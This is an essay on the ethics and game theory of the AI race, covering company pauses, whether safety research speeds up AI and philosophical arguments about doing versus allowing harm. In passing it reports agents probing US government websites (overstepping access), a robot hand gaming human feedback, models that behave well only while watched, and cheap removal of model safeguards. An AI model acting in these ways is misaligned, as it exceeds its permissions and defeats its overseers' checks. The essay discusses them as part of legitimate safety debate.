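In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of how a race affects precautions. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and μ (mu). It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0, which makes disaster certain, to 1, which removes the risk. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s.

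A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, all of them choose

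s = μ / (n × e),

where n is the number of teams, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams make each one less safe, because a small cut in safety now has more rivals to overtake.

If everyone knows everyone's ability, the strongest team wins and chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. The team in second place can overtake only by giving up more safety than the leader's lead, and at this level that is no longer worth it. A leader can therefore afford precautions only in proportion to its lead. Working through the formulas with μ = 1 gives these average risks of disaster:

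| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everybody knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

A disaster is more likely here when there are more teams. The three researchers were surprised to find that it is also more likely when teams know more about where they stand. A team that sees a rival close behind has a definite reason to cut its precautions. Without that information, it has to consider that it may be comfortably ahead and would be taking the risk for no reason.

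The percentages are not forecasts, but the model poses a problem for the race argument because no team in it is inherently more careful than the others. When the teams have no information, competition determines how careful they are, and they all choose the same level of safety. A new company with excellent intentions would just be one more team. Anthropic's founders would reply, correctly, that the model assumes this by giving every team the same values. The model also leaves out publishing safety methods, making binding agreements and dropping out.

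The result about knowledge concerns knowing how capable rivals are, not how careful they are. An outside evaluator who confirmed that a company was keeping its safety promises would make it easier for others to keep theirs. But evaluators can also reveal how fast a company is progressing, which may well lead a competitor to hurry. After Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data in the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

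### Should a company follow the rule it wants everyone to follow?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma between two companies, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both race than if they both hold back. Some philosophers think people in this position should follow the rule they would want everyone in it to follow. On that view, a company should hold back because it would want all companies to hold back.

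Carlsmith thinks this fails for AI. A company's choice can stand in for its rivals' choices only if they are reasoning in a similar way, and some rivals have said things that suggest they would carry on even if everyone else agreed to stop. A company that followed the rule would drop out without getting those rivals to stop.

This is a good answer to anyone who claims that the rule settles the matter, but it proves less than a company might like. A rival determined to race matters a great deal if it is a month behind, but much less if it is three years behind, because the others could then stop for two years and still have time to respond. Carlsmith also wrote before September 2026, when the biggest companies all said they would accept a slower pace. The reasoning can also be self-reinforcing, because when Anthropic drops a pledge on the grounds that its rivals might not pause, it gives those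 rivals evidence that Anthropic might not pause either.

The AI race may be what game theorists call an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A company that sincerely believes racing could kill everyone, including its own staff, should prefer to hold back as long as the others do too. Neither side would then want to break a mutual promise to hold back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by breaking it, so the promise means little without enforcement. The difficulty in an assurance game is finding out whether the other side is sincere. An executive who says he would slow down if his rivals did is claiming to be in this position, so he should support inspections.

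Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may build it anyway. He also thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race alone and turn to advocacy or published safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so if necessary.

### What would a pause achieve?

In an interview, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, described when he would pause if he ran an AI company. He would not set a capability level in advance at which to pause. He would see no good reason to pause over a system, however powerful, if there was a strong enough case that it was not trying to take over and would do more good than harm. If a system could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that this was its goal, he would stop and turn to safety research. Between these cases,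 when nobody knows what the system's goals are, he thinks the big question is what a pause would accomplish. Announcing one might persuade governments and competitors that the danger is real, or people might laugh and carry on. He called this an inherently difficult political judgement.

In the invented example, suppose that if every company stopped together, the extra safety work would reduce the risk to 10 per cent. Suppose also that if a company stops, fails to persuade any others to do the same and then rejoins the race, the lost time cuts its chance of being first from 30 per cent to 20.

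| What the careful company does | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Stays in the race | 22% |
| Stops for good, and nobody follows | 25% |
| Stops, nobody follows, and it returns | 23% |
| Stops, and everybody follows | 10% |

Stopping for good is better than staying if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that rivals will follow. If the company can return after a failed attempt, a chance of about 8 per cent is enough. So an executive can be nearly sure that his rivals will carry on and still have reason to try a temporary stop. To argue against trying, he has to estimate how likely they are to follow and how much ground the company would lose, because it isn't enough to say that they probably won't follow.

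Karnofsky's approach leaves this estimate to the company, which loses money if the estimate favors a pause. The estimate would be easier to trust if the company wrote down in advance what response it expected from a pause and showed that to outsiders. His test also sets no time limit, so a company could spend years unsure what goals its systems have while those systems became more dangerous.

### What the companies did in 2026

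In February 2026, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that any one company could slow down without help from regulators. The tech employees' July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", committed no company to anything. OpenAI halted training for two weeks in August. The Associated Press reported that it paused training again in late September, just after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported that it had also shelved a model due for release in October. OpenAI was reacting to failures of its own controls and did not wait for anyone else to stop. Its pauses suggest that a company can slow down without regulators' help for a few weeks.

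Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He wrote that he had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones, but he now thought that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Shared limits on the pace of progress would need the other companies' cooperation, and some would also need the government's because they raise legal problems. A deal with China would need governments. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay's publication.

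OpenAI matched the promise about evaluators, but thezvi reports that neither company has fully honoured it, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets. On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. According to the blog post *Incumbent Advantage*, the accord is 308 words long, names no auditors, sets no deadlines and calls for less than any of the companies had publicly demanded.

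At the end of November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. No incident had forced the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. A reader of StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

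A six-week delay matters when rivals are only a few months behind, but it is small compared with the speedup METR found. If Anthropic now makes two years' worth of progress at its earlier pace in one year, it would still make about 92 weeks' worth in a year that included a complete six-week halt. The delay affects only one stage of one model, so the loss is probably smaller.

*Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that outsiders could confirm the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic decides when to resume. It accepts that the schedule changed, since the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. The company's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that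 day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Embedded evaluators could check a later delay if Anthropic showed them its training schedule in advance.

Another of Anthropic's new rules gives a rough measure of how much competition limits its caution. The same blogger reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable successors. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company. He apparently thinks the right delay is four to six times as long as the one he is willing to adopt alone.

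### Stop alone, promise to stop together, or lobby?

Stopping alone is most clearly right when the race argument doesn't apply, either because the company is no safer than its rivals or because its own system shows signs of being malign. Otherwise, a permanent unilateral stop is a gamble on persuading the others, and a temporary one risks less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends pausing AI research temporarily, as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, he recommends resuming development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead allows, so he doubts a purely American slowdown would be enough.

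A company that makes a conditional commitment, promising to stop if the others do, loses nothing if they refuse. In the invented example, the risk then stays at 22 per cent. If the promise has a 10 per cent chance of getting everyone to stop, actually stopping and then returning would be the better choice only if it had at least about a 17 per cent chance of doing so. Stopping might be that much more persuasive, because it requires a sacrifice that a promise doesn't.

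A company that promises to stop only if its rivals do may be setting a condition that will never be met. *Same Song, New Ticker* described an earlier pledge by Anthropic, which applied only if every rival made the same one, as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The conditions in Anthropic's current policy have a similar weakness, because one careless competitor near the frontier is enough to cancel its promise to match others' safety. A more useful promise would name the few companies that have to join, specify what each must stop doing, and let an outside body decide whether they have stopped. It could leave out companies too far behind to catch up during the pause.

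A company that carries on while lobbying for a coordinated pause keeps its influence, but it does nothing to slow the race unless the lobbying works. The lobbying can also look self-serving. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules Amodei wants would protect Anthropic from smaller companies that can't afford to comply. That could be true of rules about audits and paperwork, but it is much less true of a limit on how fast the most advanced models improve, which would mainly constrain the leading companies.

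Amodei has not said whether he would want a pause that included everyone. His objections to a pause are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Only the first is about a race, and it would no longer apply if China stopped too. thezvi thinks Amodei should say whether the other two would still be enough for him to oppose a pause. If they would, then Anthropic's main reason for continuing is not that its rivals will, and its executives should argue that building AI is worth the risk.

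## Should safety researchers stop too?

Besides the race with other developers, Anthropic's reason for staying near the frontier is that its researchers can study safety there. Many people who would refuse to make models more powerful are glad to do this research, and they are the hardest case for a rule that people should stop working on AI. They aim to reduce the risk that makes critics want developers to stop, but making models safer also makes them better products, so their work can speed up AI development.

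Requiring every safety researcher to stop would be self-defeating, because delaying AI is of little use unless someone spends the time making it safer. The serious dispute is over which safety research reduces the risk enough to outweigh how much it speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI.

### Weighing safety against speed

Suppose each month of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. This is close to the rate in the earlier examples, where a 20 per cent risk fell by a tenth in a year. A researcher invents a technique that cuts the risk by 0.5 points, but it also makes models more useful, which attracts investment that brings dangerous AI forward by two months. Losing those two months raises the risk by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points, so the technique reduces the risk by only 0.1 points overall.

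Small changes in either assumption can make the technique harmful:

| Value of a month's delay | AI arrives 1 month sooner | 2 months sooner | 3 months sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.4 points safer | 0.3 points safer | 0.2 points safer |
| 0.2 points | 0.3 points safer | 0.1 points safer | 0.1 points riskier |
| 0.3 points | 0.2 points safer | 0.1 points riskier | 0.4 points riskier |

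How much a safety technique speeds up AI development depends on what companies would do without it. Better safety methods bring a company's next model out sooner if the company would otherwise have waited, but make little difference to timing if it would have released the model whether or not it was safe. For example, the people who built OpenAI's tighter controls in August 2026 helped to end its halt in training. Their work reduced the risk if OpenAI would otherwise have resumed with weaker controls, but perhaps not if it would have stayed halted for months.

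### The test case: reinforcement learning from human feedback

People who argue about safety research and acceleration nearly always come back to reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. It has absorbed a lot of information, but it only continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. They then usually take four steps:

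1. People write examples of good answers, and developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher scores. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from its starting point, because it might otherwise hit on nonsense that happens to score well.

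If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent with a lead of one point and 95 per cent with a lead of three. Developers therefore only need people who can recognise the better of two answers, and never have to define what makes an answer good.

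This is why RLHF began as alignment research. A backflip is very hard to describe in code, but in 2017 Christiano and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do one by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. About 900 comparisons were enough. The experiments also exposed a weakness when a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Christiano went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021).

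RLHF also made chatbots much easier to sell. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users quickly taught it to post racist abuse. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF and released in November 2022, was polite and useful enough for a mass audience. Its success set off a race among the big technology companies.

Two months later, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defended Christiano's own work on the method between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a powerful AI was for people, perhaps with AI assistance, to judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But he argued that researchers needed a working basic version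 before they could study those problems or test improvements.

Christiano also doubted that RLHF had sped AI up much. He argued that it mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. He thought avoiding it would at best have hidden how capable the models already were, making later progress faster and more abrupt. He did not claim that all research on RLHF is good, and he rejected treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

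A reader of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was baffled that Christiano played down RLHF's commercial value right after ChatGPT's success. The reader guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and credited most of this to RLHF. But ChatGPT also used a newer model than the original GPT-3, had a simple chat window and was free. OpenAI did report in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. That is a big gain in usefulness, but the small model had also learned from written examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

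In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, another participant thought someone else would probably have used RLHF anyway, because John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have found this method or one just as good. That seems likely, but it would only reduce the harm from the earlier research, not eliminate it. If that research brought the boom forward by six months, it lowered safety by 1.2 percentage points at the invented rate of 0.2 a month. Replaceability also reduces the benefit, because safety researchers would have had RLHF to study six months later anyway. If Christiano uses replaceability to excuse the acceleration, he can't also take full credit for the safety gains.

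### Nielsen's alignment dilemma

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 and declined any further involvement, thinks Christiano only partly acknowledges how much his work hastened dangerous AI. Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) compares alignment techniques to the devices that control when a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random. Similarly, he thinks AI would still be a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay.

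Nielsen concludes that anyone who takes existential risk seriously faces an "alignment dilemma". They can work on real systems, which may be the only way to learn to build safe ones, or they can refuse because the work speeds up a probably bad outcome for a small improvement in the odds. In 2023 he was torn between the two. He found practical research far better for making intellectual progress because researchers can test their ideas and discover which ones are wrong. He also regretted that the dilemma divides people who ought to be natural allies.

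Nielsen had mostly made up his mind by April 2025. In *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), he argues that the underlying danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever or whatever controls it. Suppose a member of a doomsday cult asks an AI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. An aligned model would refuse. But the understanding of biology that helps cure diseases also helps design viruses, and armies, rival companies or hobbyists will build models that don't refuse. Removing a model's safeguards can also be cheap. Kevin Esvelt's research group spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to give far more help with making pandemic viruses.

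Nielsen calls most alignment work "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to satisfy customers, governments and the press, who want well-behaved models. Companies have much less reason to pay for protection against dangerous technologies that their models help other people develop. One more alignment researcher therefore adds to something the market already provides, while making AI more profitable. Nielsen fears that many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. He advises people to almost always choose work that strengthens governance and defences outside AI companies over work that makes those companies more powerful.

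Steven Byrnes, who defended safety research with his firefighter example, objected that one superintelligent system may come to dominate the world. In that case, he argued, almost everything would depend on that system's goals, so alignment is the right aim after all. Nielsen replied that alignment is still only part of what safety requires, and that companies will always supply that part.

Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, takes the argument further with an example from biology. The Arc Institute trained a model called Evo 2 on the DNA of about 128,000 organisms, but left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. The model is very bad at producing viruses that infect humans. But because anyone can download it, Nielsen thinks that people could easily remove this limitation by training it further on such viruses, and that companies developing gene therapies have a legitimate reason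 to do so.

Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI to making matches that can't start a dangerous fire. Societies control fire by changing what surrounds the match, with building codes, fire-resistant materials, alarms and fire brigades, at a cost of more than $300 billion a year in the United States. Nielsen calls the equivalent work for AI "external alignment", and warns that such work has historically been slower and more expensive than improving a product. He doesn't have a full programme for it, but he suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA in ways that protect customers' privacy, and developing better defences against disease.

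Nielsen is right that a well-behaved model does not protect the world from a badly behaved copy. But his claim that companies will supply enough alignment is much weaker, because he also writes that markets provide safety well when a failure quickly and visibly hurts the customer, and badly when the harm is slow, hidden or falls on others. An abusive chatbot loses customers at once, but a model that behaves well only while its developers are watching may please customers for years before causing a disaster that harms everyone. Companies therefore have too little reason to pay for research that could expose such a model. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for controlling AI more capable than humans also suggests that the market has not supplied enough alignment.

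Nielsen's argument is strongest against research that makes models more pleasant and reliable to use, and much weaker against testing whether models deceive their developers or protecting models from theft. External alignment may also come too late if dangerous AI is as close as Christiano fears.

### Could safety measures make an eventual disaster worse?

In *AI Safety*, subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures could be harmful even if they work as intended. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to let her fall now and break a few bones. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

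1. AI will eventually suffer a serious safety failure, for example one that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Safety measures allow AI to become more powerful before it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The philosophers offer this as a puzzle, in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion that is hard to believe. They argue that failure is certain because safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect safety keeps getting harder to achieve, while causing damage requires no precision. Even if AI's power to protect people grew as fast as its power to harm them, a brief imbalance could be catastrophic.

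Failure is certain in the long run if the yearly chance of failure never falls below some fixed level above zero. But if that chance starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, there is about an 81 per cent chance that AI never fails. If human error instead keeps the yearly chance at 0.1 per cent, AI will eventually fail, but the chance of failure within a century is only about 10 per cent. An argument for giving up safety measures today works only if failure is both hard to avoid and fairly close.

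Doubting that failure is certain doesn't by itself defeat the argument. Suppose failure is certain without safety research and kills a million people, while a failure with the research would kill 100 million. The research then saves lives on average only if it reduces the chance of failure below 1 per cent.

A more serious flaw in this calculation is that it counts only one failure. A climber with a broken leg goes home, but AI companies can repair the fault and build something stronger. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar objection. If a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, saving the village makes his first successful attack larger, but it is still right to save it. They answer that an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one, and accept that such cases need careful weighing. Their argument therefore works only if an early disaster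 would make people stop, or at least become far more careful. The attack on Hugging Face was much too mild to count as a failure in their sense, but it gives some reason to doubt this, because companies went on building after pauses of weeks.

Their second premise also stops applying, as they concede, once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, unless it could later do something even worse. From that point, a safety measure that delays the failure gives people more years to live. The third premise is plausible for RLHF, which helped companies put stronger models into wide use, but doubtful for a test that leads a company not to release a model. The argument still gives a reason to be wary of safety measures that remove small, visible problems but leave the cause of large ones in place, because developers may then feel safe enough to continue.

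### Which jobs does 80,000 Hours rule out?

As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding work where "a primary effect" is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, at least until people know how to build it safely. Work can have more than one primary effect, so even a project that improved safety and sped up AI about equally could break the rule.

However, 80,000 Hours allows exceptions to the rule when a job probably reduces the risk by more than it adds. It guesses that much alignment research passes this test, but admits that people disagree fiercely about which research does. It would also accept an operations job that helped a safety team work with the rest of the company. It thinks the value of a communications job depends on how good the company is. It is wary of taking a harmful job now to gain skills for safety work later, but doesn't say that this is always wrong.

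80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that also advance capabilities. It chose people it considered especially well informed and knew to hold a range of views. Eleven replied, and it published their answers without names in *Anonymous advice*. By a rough count, five were open to such jobs under some conditions, three were firmly against advancing capabilities with at most narrow exceptions, and three were in between. Because the group was hand-picked and half of it didn't answer, the arguments are more informative than the totals.

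One opponent disputed that serious alignment research has to wait for more powerful models. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study and 10 years with it, and that someone will destroy the world with AGI five years after it is invented. If progress is steady, researchers can do half the work in those five years, but they need ten years before AGI to do the other half. Speeding up AI to get better models to study would cut into those ten years.

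A supporter of such jobs noted that about 6,000 people had written papers for a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would add only about a 6,000th to the total. But even a tiny share of an extinction risk can amount to thousands of expected deaths. The supporter's better point was that a worried researcher could do more good than harm by influencing colleagues and bringing useful ideas into safety work.

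The most practical answer came from an expert who thought the label "capabilities" was a poor guide to whether a project is harmful. The expert worried most about published work that makes it more efficient to train large models that understand the world. Aligning an existing model makes it more useful but adds little to that understanding, which many researchers see as a main source of the danger. On this view, RLHF was much less harmful than an equally profitable advance in training, although the money it attracted could still pay for such advances.

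The expert advised people to discuss borderline projects with others beforehand, and expected that most of these discussions would lead to a decision to go ahead. Several of the eleven experts also thought secrecy mattered. One of them, who was fairly positive about jobs at large companies, thought an employee who discovered how to reach AGI six months sooner should probably not tell her employer.

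### Inside a company or outside?

A safety researcher can speed up AI development even if she works outside the companies. If she publishes a technique that makes models more useful, every company can adopt it, as happened with RLHF. A researcher inside a company can keep the technique there, which limits the acceleration but also denies rivals the safety benefit. Publication is therefore best for methods that make models safer without making them much more profitable, such as a test for deception, and riskiest for methods that make models both safer and much more profitable.

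The case for working inside an AI company is strongest when the research needs unreleased models or the company's own systems. Outsiders can't easily check, for example, how a company monitors its agents during training. Engineers who spend time with worried safety researchers every day may also find the danger harder to ignore. But managers can move safety researchers to other work. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for different ones, and it advises employees to notice if their job changes and to be ready to quit.

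Nielsen has heard people at the major AI companies claim that only insiders can contribute meaningfully to safety. He suspects they believe this partly because the companies hire and reward people who do. But people have found important work outside these companies. *80,000 Hours' What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Her experience at OpenAI may have helped her get that job, though.

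One of the anonymous experts would be most excited by an alignment researcher who spent some time in the companies and some outside. This expert had noticed that people at companies advancing capabilities tend to hold or adopt the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to motivated reasoning and social pressure. Moving between the two would let a researcher learn how the most advanced systems work and then test her opinions among people whose salaries don't depend on those systems.

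She should also compare her work at the company with what she could achieve elsewhere. In the worked example, the technique lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but by only 0.1 after accounting for the lost time. If she could spend those years at a university on research that cut the risk by 0.2 points without speeding AI up, she should go there, even though her work at the company would have done some good.

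## Can it be wrong to take part even if taking part does good?

Some people would refuse to work at an AI company even if no other job let them do as much good, because they think it is wrong to take part. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of this problem in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George, a chemist in poor health, can't find a job. His wife supports the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get George a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older man says that the laboratory will continue its work even if George refuses, and that the job will then go to a chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the research more zealously.

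Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much they add to everyone's wellbeing, would easily conclude that George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Glover's scientist could argue only that refusing would change nothing, whereas George's refusal would make things worse.

Williams thought the utilitarian answer was wrong in George's case, and he also objected to how obvious utilitarians find it. They hold George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so if he refuses, he is responsible for what the more zealous man does in his place. Williams replied that each person has a special responsibility for his own actions. He also argued that people build their lives around certain commitments, and that utilitarianism requires George to drop his whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best results.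 Williams said this treats George as a channel for producing good results, cuts him off from the convictions his actions should come from, and so attacks his integrity.

He did not think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots the twentieth. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot.

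One utilitarian reply is that George avoids involvement at the expense of the people the weapons will kill, who have commitments of their own. Another is that integrity can't justify much by itself, since fanatics have it too. Peter Railton argued in 1984 that a person who wants the best results needn't calculate before every decision, and may do more good over a lifetime by having commitments she won't easily give up. A world with more chemists like George is probably safer. But this only explains why it is good that George is the kind of man who refuses. If the older chemist is right about the other candidate, refusing still has worse results than taking the job.

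80,000 Hours lists some jobs at AI companies, but it would not make George this offer. A staff member explained in an online discussion that it never lists a harmful job in the hope that the applicant will do less harm than someone else would, because suggesting this to a stranger is too morally fraught. It also leaves out jobs where people can do good only by doing the job badly.

Williams's argument gives George a reason to refuse, but it doesn't show that someone with different convictions must refuse too. Many safety researchers joined AI companies because they have built their lives around preventing a catastrophe, and for them integrity may count in favour of staying. Critics who think developers are obliged to stop need a reason that applies whatever the developer cares about.

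### Is doing harm worse than allowing it?

One such reason is that doing harm may be worse than allowing the same harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, such as utilitarians, judge acts only by their results and so deny this, while almost all their opponents accept it. If doing harm is no worse than allowing it, then letting distant children die of malnutrition is as bad as killing them.

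In a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver is racing to save five people from the tide, but can reach them in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must let the five die. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) follow Kagan in pointing out that this judgement needs two principles. The reasons against doing harm must be stronger than the reasons against allowing harm, and they must also be stronger than the reasons for doing good, because driving on would actively save the five.

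Foot's case also suggests how confident an engineer must be to take a job at an AI company. Someone who won't kill one person to save five gives a death she causes more than five times the weight of a death she prevents. If the job could do either good or an equal amount of harm, this weighting raises the confidence she needs that it will do good from 50 per cent to more than 83 per cent. Thomas, with his one-in-four chance of a horrible mistake, would fall short. Saunders's 95 per cent corresponds to refusing to kill one person even to save eighteen.

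The engineer doesn't need the same confidence to decline the job. If she stays away and a rival's AI kills everyone, she has at most allowed it. This gives critics a reason to treat abstaining as the default, even though it can also turn out badly.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject the excuse that someone else would do the harm, which an engineer might make because her work passes through managers, customers and eventually the AI system itself. In their example, a brutal dictator wants to buy weapons to murder civilians, and will get them from a less scrupulous dealer if an arms trader refuses. It still seems wrong for the trader to sell them, although the dictator would do the killing. In another example, an illusionist invites an audience member to press a button on a box containing millions of mechanisms that nobody understands. When the machine has finished, a person in the front row will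 be dead. Anyone who presses the button has killed that person, however obscure the machinery. Training a neural network is uncomfortably similar, except that the developer doesn't know whether anyone will die.

The arms trader also shows why some philosophers aren't satisfied by the excuse of replaceability. On one common account, an act harms someone only if that person would otherwise have been better off. By that account, the trader harms nobody, because the civilians would have died anyway. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) defends, as one part of her view, a different account on which harm means leaving people worse off than they were before. By that measure, a company that destroyed the world would have harmed everyone, even if a rival would have done the same a week later.

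But the comparison with Foot's driver is unfair to AI developers in one way. The person on the path gets nothing from the rescue, whereas a careful developer hopes to protect the same people she puts at risk, as a surgeon does. People let surgeons take risks with their lives that they would never accept from a driver, but surgeons ask for their consent before operating.

### The paralysis argument

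If harm counts so much more than good, then driving to the supermarket may be wrong too. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that almost any act changes who will be born. Holding up traffic slightly can change when a couple conceives, and a difference of milliseconds probably changes which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. The child who is born would not otherwise have existed, and will affect other people's lives in the same way. American motorists have three or four accidents each in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so every hundred extra motorists will together be involved in about one fatal crash.

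The trip also prevents crashes, because other drivers are never born. A natural reply, which Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, mention, is that unforeseen benefits are as likely as unforeseen harms. That reply works for consequentialists. It doesn't work for anyone who thinks a death she causes counts six times as much as a death she prevents. If a drive to buy milk eventually causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others, it scores

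1,000 − 6 × 1,000 = −5,000,

and the milk won't make up the difference. If she stays at home, people will still live and die by chance, but she will merely have allowed it. She should therefore do as little as possible for the rest of her life.

MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate the problem with enchanted dice. You earn a dollar each time you roll them, but a low total saves a life and a high total kills someone. Most people who think it is especially bad to do harm would refuse to roll. Yet an ordinary day is much like rolling the dice many times.

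Someone might try to restore the balance by giving extra weight to good that a person does herself. MacAskill and Mogensen test this with the case of a doctor who has one vial of medicine. She can use it to save one patient, or give it to a colleague who will save five others she can't reach. If saving a life personally counted six times as much as letting someone else save it, the doctor should save the one, which is absurd.

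The two philosophers treat the conclusion that people should sit still until they starve as a sign that something is wrong with the principles behind it. Critics of AI companies who rely on those principles therefore have a problem, because the same reasoning implies that it would be wrong for them to hold a protest.

### How might someone escape paralysis?

The philosopher James Lenman thinks people should ordinarily ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee, but MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that anyone can say exactly which effects people may ignore. Suppose people may ignore any possible result less likely than a certain threshold. A man is about to press a button whose chance of killing one person is slightly below that threshold when he learns that it might instead kill a million. He obviously ought to reconsider. So the more deaths an act might cause,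 the smaller the chance that people may ignore, and AI might cause more deaths than anything else.

Another way to resist the argument is to deny that sitting still only allows harm. If an earthquake throws a man on top of someone who will suffocate unless he moves, he does more than let her die if he stays there. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual, and that apart from them their argument would still recommend something nearly as bad as sitting still. But the case is relevant to developers, because an engineer who has already helped to build a dangerous system may not escape responsibility for it by resigning, particularly if she is one of the few people who could make it safer.

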